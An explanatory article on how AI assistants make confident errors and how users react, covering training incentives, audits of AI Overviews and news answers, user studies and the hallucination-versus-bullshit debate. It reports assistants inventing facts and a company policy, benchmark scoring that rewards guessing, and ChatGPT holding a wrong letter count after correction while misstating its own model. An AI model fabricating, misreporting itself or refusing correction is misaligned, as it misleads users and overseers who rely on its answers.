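# Public trust in AI assistants after confident errors

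## What is a confident error, and how often do assistants make one?

AI assistants answer questions in ordinary language using a language model, a program that learned to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Examples include ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Their answers are often right, but the wording of a wrong answer may give no hint that it is wrong.

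In November 2025, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three assistants "What does PGGB stand for?" and reported the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named an investment fund and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were made up, though the initials do belong to a real organization, the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the assistants replied "I don't know" or asked where the user had seen the abbreviation.

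A confident error is a false answer that carries no sign of doubt. Such errors are usually called hallucinations, meaning false or invented content that a language model presents as fact, but usage varies, and some people reserve the word for pure invention. In 2025 the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Copilot what NATO does. Copilot answered that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, and cited a real CBC article from 2023. To a reader this is a confident error, but the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), classifies it as outdated information and keeps "hallucinations" for fabricated facts.

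Self-contradiction is a different failure, in which an assistant's statements conflict within one answer or across several. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Copilot in May 2025 who the Pope was, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date of his death, according to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). A reader can catch that kind of error without knowing the right answer, which is rarely true of an invented acronym.

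Trust is a person's expectation that an assistant will serve them well under uncertainty, while reliance is acting on its answers. One often occurs without the other. For example, someone may distrust an assistant but still paste its answer into an email because checking it would take an hour.

"Calibration" also has two meanings here. Model calibration is the match between the confidence a system expresses and how often it is right. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable it is. When trust calibration is poor, people tend to accept wrong answers (overreliance) or reject right ones (underreliance).

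### Why the falsehoods come out fluent

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Nothing in that text is labelled true or false. Training rewards continuations that resemble the text, and a plausible falsehood resembles it about as well as a fact does. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that models make almost no spelling mistakes because spelling follows rules they can learn from examples, but they get dates such as birthdays wrong because those follow no rule. OpenAI compares this to training a program to label photographs of pets with each pet's date of birth, which would fail however advanced the program was.

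The research paper behind that post, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turns the intuition into a theorem. Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Now imagine a sorting task in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random, and a classifier has to tell them apart. Any language model can do this job if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

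error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate on the sorting task) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last two terms are usually small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The term δ measures a weak form of miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model places on statements above the threshold and the probability the training text places on them. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero. The first term therefore matters most. Where nothing in the data separates the right date from the wrong ones, sorting them is close to tossing a coin, so the sorting error rate approaches one half and the model's error rate approaches one.

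A second result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appeared only once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample had missed. Capitals of countries appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

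All this holds even if the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, so the true error rates may be higher. Rarity also doesn't explain every error. Books and journal articles are mentioned often online, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest in their 2026 article that a neural network is a poor way to store a catalogue. Rarity doesn't explain letter-counting errors either. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Models process text in chunks of several letters, and a later DeepSeek model that spelled the word out step by step got the correct answer of one.

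Later stages of training are meant to remove such errors, and they remove many, but they can also encourage them. For example, developers commonly have people rate answers and then train the model towards the higher-rated ones. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a smooth fabrication can score higher than an admission of ignorance.

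The other pressure, and the one OpenAI emphasises, is how the field scores models. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests of language models in 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Suppose a model taking a 100-question test reliably answers 60 questions correctly, and its best guess on the other 40 is right one time in four. It gets 70 right and 30 wrong if it answers everything, or 60 right and none wrong if it abstains on the hard questions. A leaderboard that counts only right answers therefore ranks guessing above abstaining. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would score 40 and abstaining would still score 60.

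If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses L points, and an abstention scores zero, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). That is positive only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). With no penalty, every guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 only above 75%, and a penalty of 9 only above 90%.

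Something similar happened with two of OpenAI's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The test sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*. The first three columns below show OpenAI's published results in per cent, and the last applies the one-point penalty to them.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
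|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 |

By the usual measure o4-mini is slightly the better model. It also produced nearly three times as many false answers.

In 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran a larger experiment on four leading models of late 2025. They had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. Their published scores imply that this reduced Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to about 9%. Its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have rejected the change. When the researchers told the models in the question that each error would lose three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the change. They were so poorly calibrated that they would have scored higher by never answering.

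This is good evidence that scoring decides whether a fix looks like an improvement. It is much weaker evidence about how many errors in real products come from leaderboard pressure, which nobody in this work measured. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI when they did the research, and it is convenient for OpenAI to place part of the cause in tests that the whole industry shares. The account is still plausible, partly because models do seem to have usable information about their own uncertainty, some of which never appears in their answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 showed good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

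Whether hallucinations are inevitable depends on what counts as one. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program that looks up answers in a fixed list, and outputs "I don't know" for any question not on it, would never hallucinate. These results are compatible because a program that abstains also fails to match the truth. A model can avoid false statements by declining to answer, but this makes it less useful, and its maker has to be willing to accept that.

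### What the audits found

In the most widely reported recent measurement, The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up that builds tools for checking AI output, to run the SimpleQA questions through Google Search and grade the AI Overviews. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, The Star's reprint of the Times's April 2026 article, reports that 85% of the overviews were right in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model generated the harder answers, and 91% were right in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3. Over the same months, the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

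One overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home in Kingston opened as a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. The overview linked to three pages: a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog that was vague about the date, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987.

Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, published the method a few days later. From the 4,326 searches, Oumi kept only the overviews whose cited passages it could retrieve, which left 1,609 in the Gemini 3 round. Of these, 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and supported by their sources in every claim. This standard is strict, because an overview contained about three claims on average and one unsupported claim was enough to fail it. A third of all claims were unsupported. Webb calls these "hallucinations", but an unsupported claim may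 still be true.

The comparison between the two Gemini versions uses much less data, because only 158 questions produced usable overviews in both rounds. On those questions, wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, a difference of about eight questions. The newspaper's figures of 37% and 56% for correct answers that are hard to check also match this small comparison, but as shares of all overviews. As shares of correct overviews, they are about 42% and 60%, which is still an increase. The figure in the larger Gemini 3 sample is 57%, so the finding that many correct answers are hard to check still holds, but the size of the change since Gemini 2 is uncertain.

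Google called the study flawed. Its spokesman, Ned Adriance, said that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and that it "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". The first objection is the weaker one. Google prefers its own version of the benchmark, which keeps about a quarter of the questions and has fact-checked answers, but Webb reports that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. That difference matters when the error rate is 9%, but it doesn't account for most of the errors.

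The complaint about the questions is fair. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI selected SimpleQA questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, and meant them for models without internet access. Few people search for facts as obscure as the year a cellist entered a hall of fame. The 9% therefore doesn't tell us how often ordinary searches go wrong. The rate may well be lower for simple factual searches, and it could be higher for searches that SimpleQA leaves out, such as those about recent news. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about it.

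The newspaper, and then its readers, also raised the problem that one AI was grading another. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether answers were correct, and Oumi's own model judged whether sources supported them. Oumi checked samples by hand. On 25 accurate overviews, it found no false positives from its own model and about 3% false negatives. This is reassuring, but a sample that small cannot exclude an error rate of several per cent. Judging correctness against a known answer is also easier than finding the answer. The grading therefore probably did not distort the 91% by much. The support figures deserve more caution, because Oumi could not see exactly which text Google had fed to Gemini, and because Oumi sells the kind of tool that produced them.

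In a study by the EBU and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions about news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Some broadcasters added questions of their own. A total of 271 journalists rated just over 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions. A significant issue was one that could materially mislead the reader.

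That headline figure covers much more than confident errors. Sourcing was the largest problem, with 31% of answers lacking links or using links that did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotation, affected 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, but this came almost entirely from sourcing. All four assistants had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18% and 22%.

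The broadcasters also found that the assistants answered with confidence, refusing only 17 of 3,113 questions. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini said this was a misconception and suggested that science-fiction films might have confused the user. In fact, two astronauts had spent about nine months on the space station after their spacecraft malfunctioned.

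Some features of the audit may have raised the count. Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the graders worked for organisations with a stake in how assistants treat that material. But audiences really ask these questions, and nobody chose them to trip the assistants up. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the first round, which used answers from December 2024, to 37% in this one, and the share of inaccurate answers fell from 31% to 25%. The products tested ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now well behind the best available.

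A newer test comes from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, which published results in August 2026. Starting in February, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question just before publishing each fact check, and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. In one, Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model took an AI-generated picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window for a real photograph. Full Fact counted 33 errors from before publication and six from after, and each may cover wrong answers from as many as four models. It did not state how many questions it had asked, so the results don't give an error rate.

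OpenAI and Google objected to the method. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used the developer interface, which differs from the ChatGPT that consumers see, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Both points are fair, and the second is especially important when the question is whether a picture is genuine. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it tried them. Two of the three models were from an older generation, but the newer one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, appears in seven of the 33 entries from before publication. Google's retest is weak evidence of what a user would have read on the first day, because Google ran it after Full Fact had got in touch, when an assistant could already find fact checks online. Full Fact had seen several wrong answers become correct once its articles appeared.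 X did not comment on Grok.

### Why the rates do not line up, and why small ones still matter

Published error rates for Google's Gemini technology include 9%, 28%, about 20% and 76%. All of them can be correct because they measure different things, so they don't show a trend or provide a basis for ranking products. The 9% is for AI Overviews, which draw on search results, answering SimpleQA questions. The 28% is Google's own figure for Gemini 3, which The Star's article reports alongside Oumi's results; Google says AI Overviews do better than the model alone. The figure of about 20% is for an older, free version of Gemini answering questions about the news, as judged by journalists. It rises to 76% when problems with sourcing, context and tone are also counted. Even within one audit, the rate depends heavily on the question. Leaving sourcing aside, the EBU found significant issues in 9%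 of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. None of these studies measures how likely a user's next answer is to be wrong. The Decoder adds that Oumi did not compare AI Overviews with ordinary search results, which also contain errors.

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. Applying the 9% error rate to all of them gives about 50 million wrong answers an hour, which is the source of the newspaper's "tens of millions". *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a total of up to 225 billion a year, or about 600 million a day. That is half as many, which matches the assumption that half of all searches show an overview. Both calculations apply an error rate from deliberately hard questions to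 everything people type into Google, so neither total is very reliable.

Even if the true error rate were fifty times lower than Oumi's, at 0.18%, and only half of searches showed an overview, Google would still be publishing about half a million false answers an hour. But someone who read ten overviews a day would see a false one only about every eight weeks, after several hundred correct ones.

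## How do users and commentators react when an assistant is confidently wrong?

When a confident error becomes public, people post screenshots and jokes, journalists write about it, and occasionally investors sell shares. But most errors stay in private conversations, where the user may correct the assistant, ask again, give up, or carry on without noticing. Public reactions are far easier to observe, but they don't reliably show how users react in private.

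### Ridicule, headlines and share prices

The best-known early case came from an advertisement. On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, and demonstrated it in a short clip on Twitter. In the clip, a user asks what new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they can tell their nine-year-old about. Bard answered, among other things, that the telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done that in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake two days after the launch, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value that day (Coulter and Bensinger, 2023, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*). Social media users remarked that Google could have checked the claim by googling it (Olson, 2023, *Google’s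 AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*).

Investors had other bad news that day, although that headline attributes the whole loss to one wrong answer. Google held a presentation that did not explain how or when it would add Bard to its search engine. A day earlier, Microsoft had announced that a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT built in was already available. Microsoft's shares rose about 3% while Alphabet's fell by as much as 9%. Olson wrote that Alphabet's shares had balanced out by the close, but Coulter and Bensinger described them as roughly flat only in after-hours trading. The episode is better evidence of how nervous investors were about Google's search business than of how much a confident error costs a company.

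Microsoft's demonstration contained worse mistakes, which took about a week to come out. A Microsoft executive had asked Bing for the main points of an earnings report from the clothing company Gap. Bing gave an adjusted operating margin of 5.9% when the report said 3.9%, and forecast rising sales when Gap expected a decline. *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023) reported that Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, found these errors. Someone who acted on Bing's figures could have lost money, while Bard's mistake was nearly harmless. But Bard's mistake was easier to spot, because an astronomer can recognize a wrong claim about planets from memory, while checking an operating margin requires opening the earnings report. Gordon's article makes a similar mistake. It says that Bard credited the telescope with discovering the first planet outside the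 solar system, and that the Very Large Telescope made that discovery in 2004. Bard's claim was about pictures, and astronomers had been discovering such planets since the 1990s.

The errors that spread furthest tend to be obvious at a glance. In May 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews, one overview gave a pizza recipe with an eighth of a cup of glue, and another recommended eating at least one small rock a day. *Can AI tools meet journalistic standards*, in the Columbia Journalism Review, traces the glue to a twelve-year-old Reddit thread and the rocks to the satirical newspaper The Onion. Errors like these are easy to share as screenshots, but almost nobody would follow the advice. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns mainly about the opposite kind of error, false answers that sound convincing enough for readers to miss. The public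 record therefore overrepresents absurd errors relative to plausible ones.

Plausible errors become public when they harm the people who believe them. In April 2025 a support bot for Cursor, a programming tool, told several customers that they could no longer use Cursor on more than one computer. No such policy existed. Customers complained angrily online and some cancelled their accounts, and some grew angrier when they learned that the bot had made the policy up, according to The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025). They were first angry with the company over the policy, because they had completely believed the bot.

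### What users do inside the conversation

An error that the user misses produces no reaction. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) calls a failure visible when the user corrects it, complains or repeats the request, and invisible when the answer is wrong or inadequate but the user doesn't flag it, and may even say thank you. Records of conversations mostly capture reactions to visible failures.

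The largest study of how users respond to answers is *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026). It covers 489,283 pairs, each an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from 98,007 English-language conversations. Some were conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity that people had shared publicly, and the rest came from ChatGPT users in the United States who had agreed to let researchers collect their chats. A language model sorted the users' messages into checking (asking "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?"), challenging (saying the answer was wrong or offering a different one) and accepting (simply going on). The researchers excluded about a quarter of the pairs because the answer made no checkable claim or the user did not respond to it.

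Of the remaining 368,644 replies, 28.7% checked or challenged the answer. Nobody established which answers were right, so this figure does not measure the share of errors that users catch. Many of the users who did not object had been given a correct answer and had no reason to, and some of those who objected were presumably wrong.

Accepting an answer in the chat also doesn't mean believing it. A user may have looked the claim up elsewhere, or privately dismissed it and changed the subject, and the transcript would look the same. The data excluded answers that got no reply, so the study missed anyone who read a bad answer and closed the window. One human reviewer agreed with about 90% of the "checking" and "challenging" labels but only 81% of the "accepting" ones. If all the mistaken "accepting" labels were really checks or challenges, the true share would be around 40%. People who publish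 their conversations may also not be typical users.

Biswas and Lin also found that about 31.9% of answers appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained an explicit web address, a ratio of 24 to 1. The first figure is probably too high, since only two-thirds of about 20 flagged answers checked by hand really contained such an appeal. Correcting for this would reduce the ratio to about 16 to 1. The second figure may be too low, because the saved conversations can omit source panels that users saw on screen. Even so, users could infer almost nothing from an appeal to authority about whether the answer came with a link.

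The wording of an answer was only weakly related to what users did next. After answers that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher than after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher, after adjusting for the topic, the model and the length of the answer. Predictions of the user's response based on features of the answer scored 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the topic, the purpose of the request and the stage of the conversation scored 0.59, which is also poor. These are correlations in ordinary use, where an assistant may hedge because the question is hard, so they don't show what would happen if a company made its assistant hedge more.

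Doubt was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five usable exchanges, users checked or challenged the assistant more than 70% of the time. Such conversations were nearly three times as common in technical help as in writing. One likely reason is that users can tell immediately that an answer is wrong when its code fails to run, but may not notice a false sentence in an essay.

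Users respond much more actively when something has visibly gone wrong. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai between 25 April and 9 May 2026. Anthropic supplied the data and ran the analysis tool, which uses a language model to label each conversation. The study found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. Friction is much broader than error and includes vague requests and misunderstandings. Hallucination was the source in only 8.3% of the conversations with friction, or about 4% of all conversations. These figures count only hallucinations that the model could recognise from the transcript.

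Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. Most often (49.7%), they corrected the assistant or supplied what was missing. In another 22.3%, they restated the request. According to the same automated labelling, correcting a factual error led to a productive outcome 76.8% of the time, and challenging the assistant's reasoning did so 81.5% of the time. An outcome counted as productive if the exchange brought clarification, refinement or learning, so the final answer could still be wrong. An assistant may also drop a correct answer when a user objects.

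The 28.7% figure covers all replies to checkable claims, while the 78.7% figure covers only conversations in which a problem had already appeared, so the two don't conflict. Together they suggest that users seldom question an answer without a reason, and usually act when they have one. Neither study could detect users leaving. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found in undergraduates' chat logs that wrong or contradictory answers predicted less continued engagement, which hints that some users do leave.

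### What users say about their trust

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who had used a language model, 82% knew that assistants hallucinate and 68% said they had experienced it themselves. Asked how this had affected their trust, 49% said it was unchanged, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot.

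Users reported unchanged trust for different reasons. One participant said they had been very sceptical from the beginning, and so had little trust to lose. Another still put their trust at 90–95% because the answers were usually very good. Others may never have noticed an error, since 18% of users said they had not experienced one and 14% were unsure. The 49% figure for unchanged trust therefore doesn't mean that half of users saw errors and were unbothered by them.

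The large losses of trust are also hard to interpret. The survey showed participants an example of a hallucination, and a few who had not known about the problem seem to have lost trust while filling it in. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure", and another, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered about giving it up. For these people, discovering that confident errors exist mattered more than any particular error. Others said they lost trust slowly over months of use. The survey could not measure how much a given error reduces trust, which would require experiments.

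Some participants said they adjust their trust to what is at stake. "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," one wrote, but the figure fell to 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Another relied heavily on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on important, complex matters in an unfamiliar field. Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead to calibrated trust rather than blanket mistrust. The absence of blanket mistrust is well supported, but the evidence doesn't show that trust was calibrated. Only 11% described adjusting their trust in this way, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone's trust matched how often the assistant was right. They recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the sample may also have been unusually well informed.

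Behaviour on Claude.ai fits the idea that people take more care when more is at stake. Shao and colleagues found that users mainly accepted the output as it was in 21% of conversations about trivial, reversible tasks, but in only 13% of those about high-stakes ones. Users still brought important work to the assistant, and 56% of the conversations that involved an actual task concerned something with serious consequences, such as work that would affect outsiders or be hard to undo.

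Strong emotion seems to be fairly rare. In the German-language survey, 9% of participants expressed feelings such as annoyance or worry. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) collected 152 comments from 58 students, and nearly all only described the errors. A few students were upset or surprised, including one who found it "quite astonishing for such a simple mistake to be done by an AI". About 4% of the comments blamed a flaw in the prompt, such as excessive length or vagueness.

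### "Hallucination", "bullshit" and indifference to truth

Some commentators object to calling an assistant's confident errors "hallucinations". *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes the objection that a hallucination is a false perception, and language models don't perceive anything. Researchers also disagree about what the word covers. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collected definitions from the literature in a table with more than 300 entries. One definition covers any plausible but incorrect information, another includes errors of reasoning, and in a third, models are "convinced" of the facts they make up.

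The most popular replacement is "bullshit," as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defines it in his essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, only whether it has the desired effect, so bullshit can be true.

Applying Frankfurt's concept of bullshit to a machine seems to require a machine that can care about something. *The Polite Liar* (2025) avoids this problem by defining bullshit by how a system is built: any process rewarded for sounding convincing, whether or not it is accurate, produces "bullshit without bullshitter". *Machine Bullshit* (2025) instead treats AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, and proposes a Bullshit Index to measure their indifference to truth. The ethicist Carissa Véliz makes a similar point without using the word, saying in *7 ways we're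 trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that AI gets things wrong "because it wasn't designed to get it right".

This describes pretraining well, because nothing at that stage marks which statements are true. It describes finished assistants less well, because developers then train and test them for correct answers, and models often have usable information about their own uncertainty. If a model's answers to the same question tend to agree when they are right and differ when they are wrong, its output depends partly on what is true. *Machine Bullshit* itself found that training on human ratings was associated with more indifference to truth, especially more true but misleading statements. If indifference can rise with one kind of training, it is a matter of degree, and another kind might reduce it.

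*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) argues that the same process generates true and false sentences, so "hallucination" is only a label that people attach afterwards, and that no algorithm for truth could separate the two. The fluent wording does not show which sentences are false. But people also discover their own errors afterwards, and this doesn't make the errors subjective. And in many areas, programs can separate true from false, for example by running code or checking a mathematical proof step by step.

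The charge of indifference to truth also fits some outputs better than others. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that people don't hold apologies to the standard of truth they apply to assertions, so indifference to truth isn't what makes an insincere apology wrong.

"Hallucination" wrongly suggests an occasional lapse in a system that otherwise sees the world, while "bullshit" correctly draws attention to what training rewards. Both words have their uses, but neither helps a user decide whether to accept the next answer, because how much a speaker cares about truth doesn't determine how often they are right.

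### Does a silly mistake show general incompetence?

Errors such as recommending glue on pizza make AI tools "seem incapable of even basic common sense", according to CJR. When a person makes an error like this, it is often reasonable to doubt their competence in general. An adult who recommended eating rocks would probably be a bad source on other subjects too, because people who can do hard things can usually do easy ones.

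An AI system can make silly mistakes without being incompetent in general. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Silly mistakes often have narrow causes. The advice to eat rocks came from treating satire as a source, and models miscount letters partly because they process text in chunks. Such mistakes are weak evidence of how well a system can reason about geometry.

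Disproving the conjecture also doesn't show that AI search summaries are reliable. An internal model produced the disproof, not the product that writes summaries above search results, and experts checked the proof before anyone relied on it. A user who asks about a news event gets neither that model nor an expert check. A silly mistake is still good evidence of how the same product will handle similar questions. Someone who sees an AI Overview repeat a joke as fact has reason to be wary of AI Overviews on other subjects where jokes and hoaxes are common.

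Error rates have fallen in repeated audits, which partly supports a related view that errors are becoming too rare to matter much. Commentary often lags behind the audits. Stokel-Walker's June 2026 article, for example, still cites the first round of the BBC's audit, from December 2024, rather than the lower figure from the second. But fewer errors don't necessarily mean less harm. Axios suggests that people might stop checking once assistants are accurate often enough, so a larger share of the remaining errors would go unnoticed. This prediction is plausible, but the conversation studies can't test it because they did not measure whether users' doubts tracked the accuracy of the answers.

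### Can users simply check?

Another common conclusion is that users should treat an answer as a starting point and verify it. This is sound advice when checking is quick, such as taking a minute to look up when a museum opened. Checking can be much harder, as an experience at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, shows.

In spring 2026, the reporter Justin Elliott and his colleagues were about to publish an investigation of a Texas businessman who, as far as they could tell, had struggled for years to fund a single oil refinery. Then they found the website of another company he had incorporated, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, which described a multinational with more than 850 employees and storage for 28 million barrels of oil at six sites around the world. Elliott recalls in ProPublica's *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026) that he briefly panicked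 that they had missed a major business.

Google's AI Overview made the company look more genuine. When Elliott searched for its name, the overview described the business at length. When he searched for an award the company claimed on its website to have won, the overview listed it among "recent notable recipients" and included praise for its rapid expansion. The company existed as a legal entity, but everything on its website appeared to be fictional.

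The reporters worked this out without the assistant's help. They found no trace of the executives online. The Texas phone numbers were dead when the reporters called, and they also appeared in listings for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. The website's code contained a leftover message inviting its creator to request a feature "in your next prompt", and the domain registration led to a firm that sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month.

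Under the stricter definitions, the overview may not count as a hallucination, since it seems to have repeated a web page. A reader who followed the usual advice to click through to the source would have found the same fiction there. Elliott was not fooled for long, but he had weeks of research that contradicted the website, colleagues to help, and a professional reason to keep looking. Someone who only wanted to know whether the company was real would probably have stopped at the overview.

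Checking inside the chat has a different weakness, because a user who asks "Are you sure?" is consulting the system that produced the claim. Biswas and Lin counted that as checking even though it brings in no outside evidence. When an answer cites "research" without a link, the user first has to find out which research that is. Doing this for every answer would take up much of the time the assistant saves, so users have to choose which answers to check, and a confident error gives them no reason to check it.

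## What happens when an assistant contradicts itself or changes its answer?

An assistant can be inconsistent by contradicting itself within one answer, giving different answers to the same question, sticking to a plain error after the user has pointed it out, or dropping its answer when the user objects. The last of these is an answer reversal, whether or not the objection was sound.

A logic puzzle shows how the first two happen. Keira, the oldest child in her family, has a brother. Clarissa, the youngest in hers, also has a brother. Olive, the youngest in hers, has a sister. The puzzle asks which of them has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) prints ten of the answers OpenAI's GPT-4 gave when it was asked the puzzle repeatedly. Eight opened by naming Keira and two by naming Clarissa.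 Several of the eight then contradicted their opening, for example by explaining that Keira's brother must be younger because she is the oldest. One began with Keira and ended with Clarissa.

The differences come from random sampling. A language model gives each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability. The software then picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. Once the software has picked "Keira", the model continues from there, even if the reasoning that follows points to someone else. Suppose an assistant gives the right answer 70% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 30%. Two people who ask it the same question will get conflicting answers 42% of the time, and both answers may sound equally sure.

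### The e's in "seventeen"

*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video that a content creator known as Husk posted on 13 September 2026. In it, he asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen". It said three, but there are four. It then spelled the word correctly and said three again. After Husk objected several times, ChatGPT said "Alright", but when he asked whether it now agreed, it answered "No, it's still three". ChatGPT had also said it was running on GPT-6.

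An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that voice mode actually ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1. That model can pass hard questions to a more powerful one but did not do so in the video. Husk asked why a user's repeated objections would not trigger this, and the employee called that a "good point".

The reply identifies which model produced the answer, which means ChatGPT was also wrong about its own model. The reply doesn't explain why GPT-Live-1 miscounted or why it never changed its answer. Landymore objects that few users know about this hidden routing, so they can't tell when a weaker model is answering them.

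The miscount may come from tokens, the chunks of several letters in which models process text. Tokens could explain ChatGPT's first "three", but they don't explain well why it repeated that answer after spelling the word out, since spelling separates the letters.

Those later answers may have more to do with the conversation itself, because a model's earlier replies are part of the text it continues. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mostly on short moral dilemmas. Models that were asked to answer again, without any objection, departed from their earlier answer far less often than they would have if they had been answering afresh. They changed even less often when the earlier answer came with a written rationale. These were typed moral questions, so the finding only suggests what happened in a spoken argument about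 spelling.

### "2026 is next year"

Firstpost's *'2026 is next year'* reported on 7 January 2026 that a user had asked Google whether 2027 was next year. The AI Overview answered, "No, 2027 is not next year. 2026 is next year." The answer would have been correct a week earlier. Elon Musk, who owns a competing assistant, commented, "Room for improvement."

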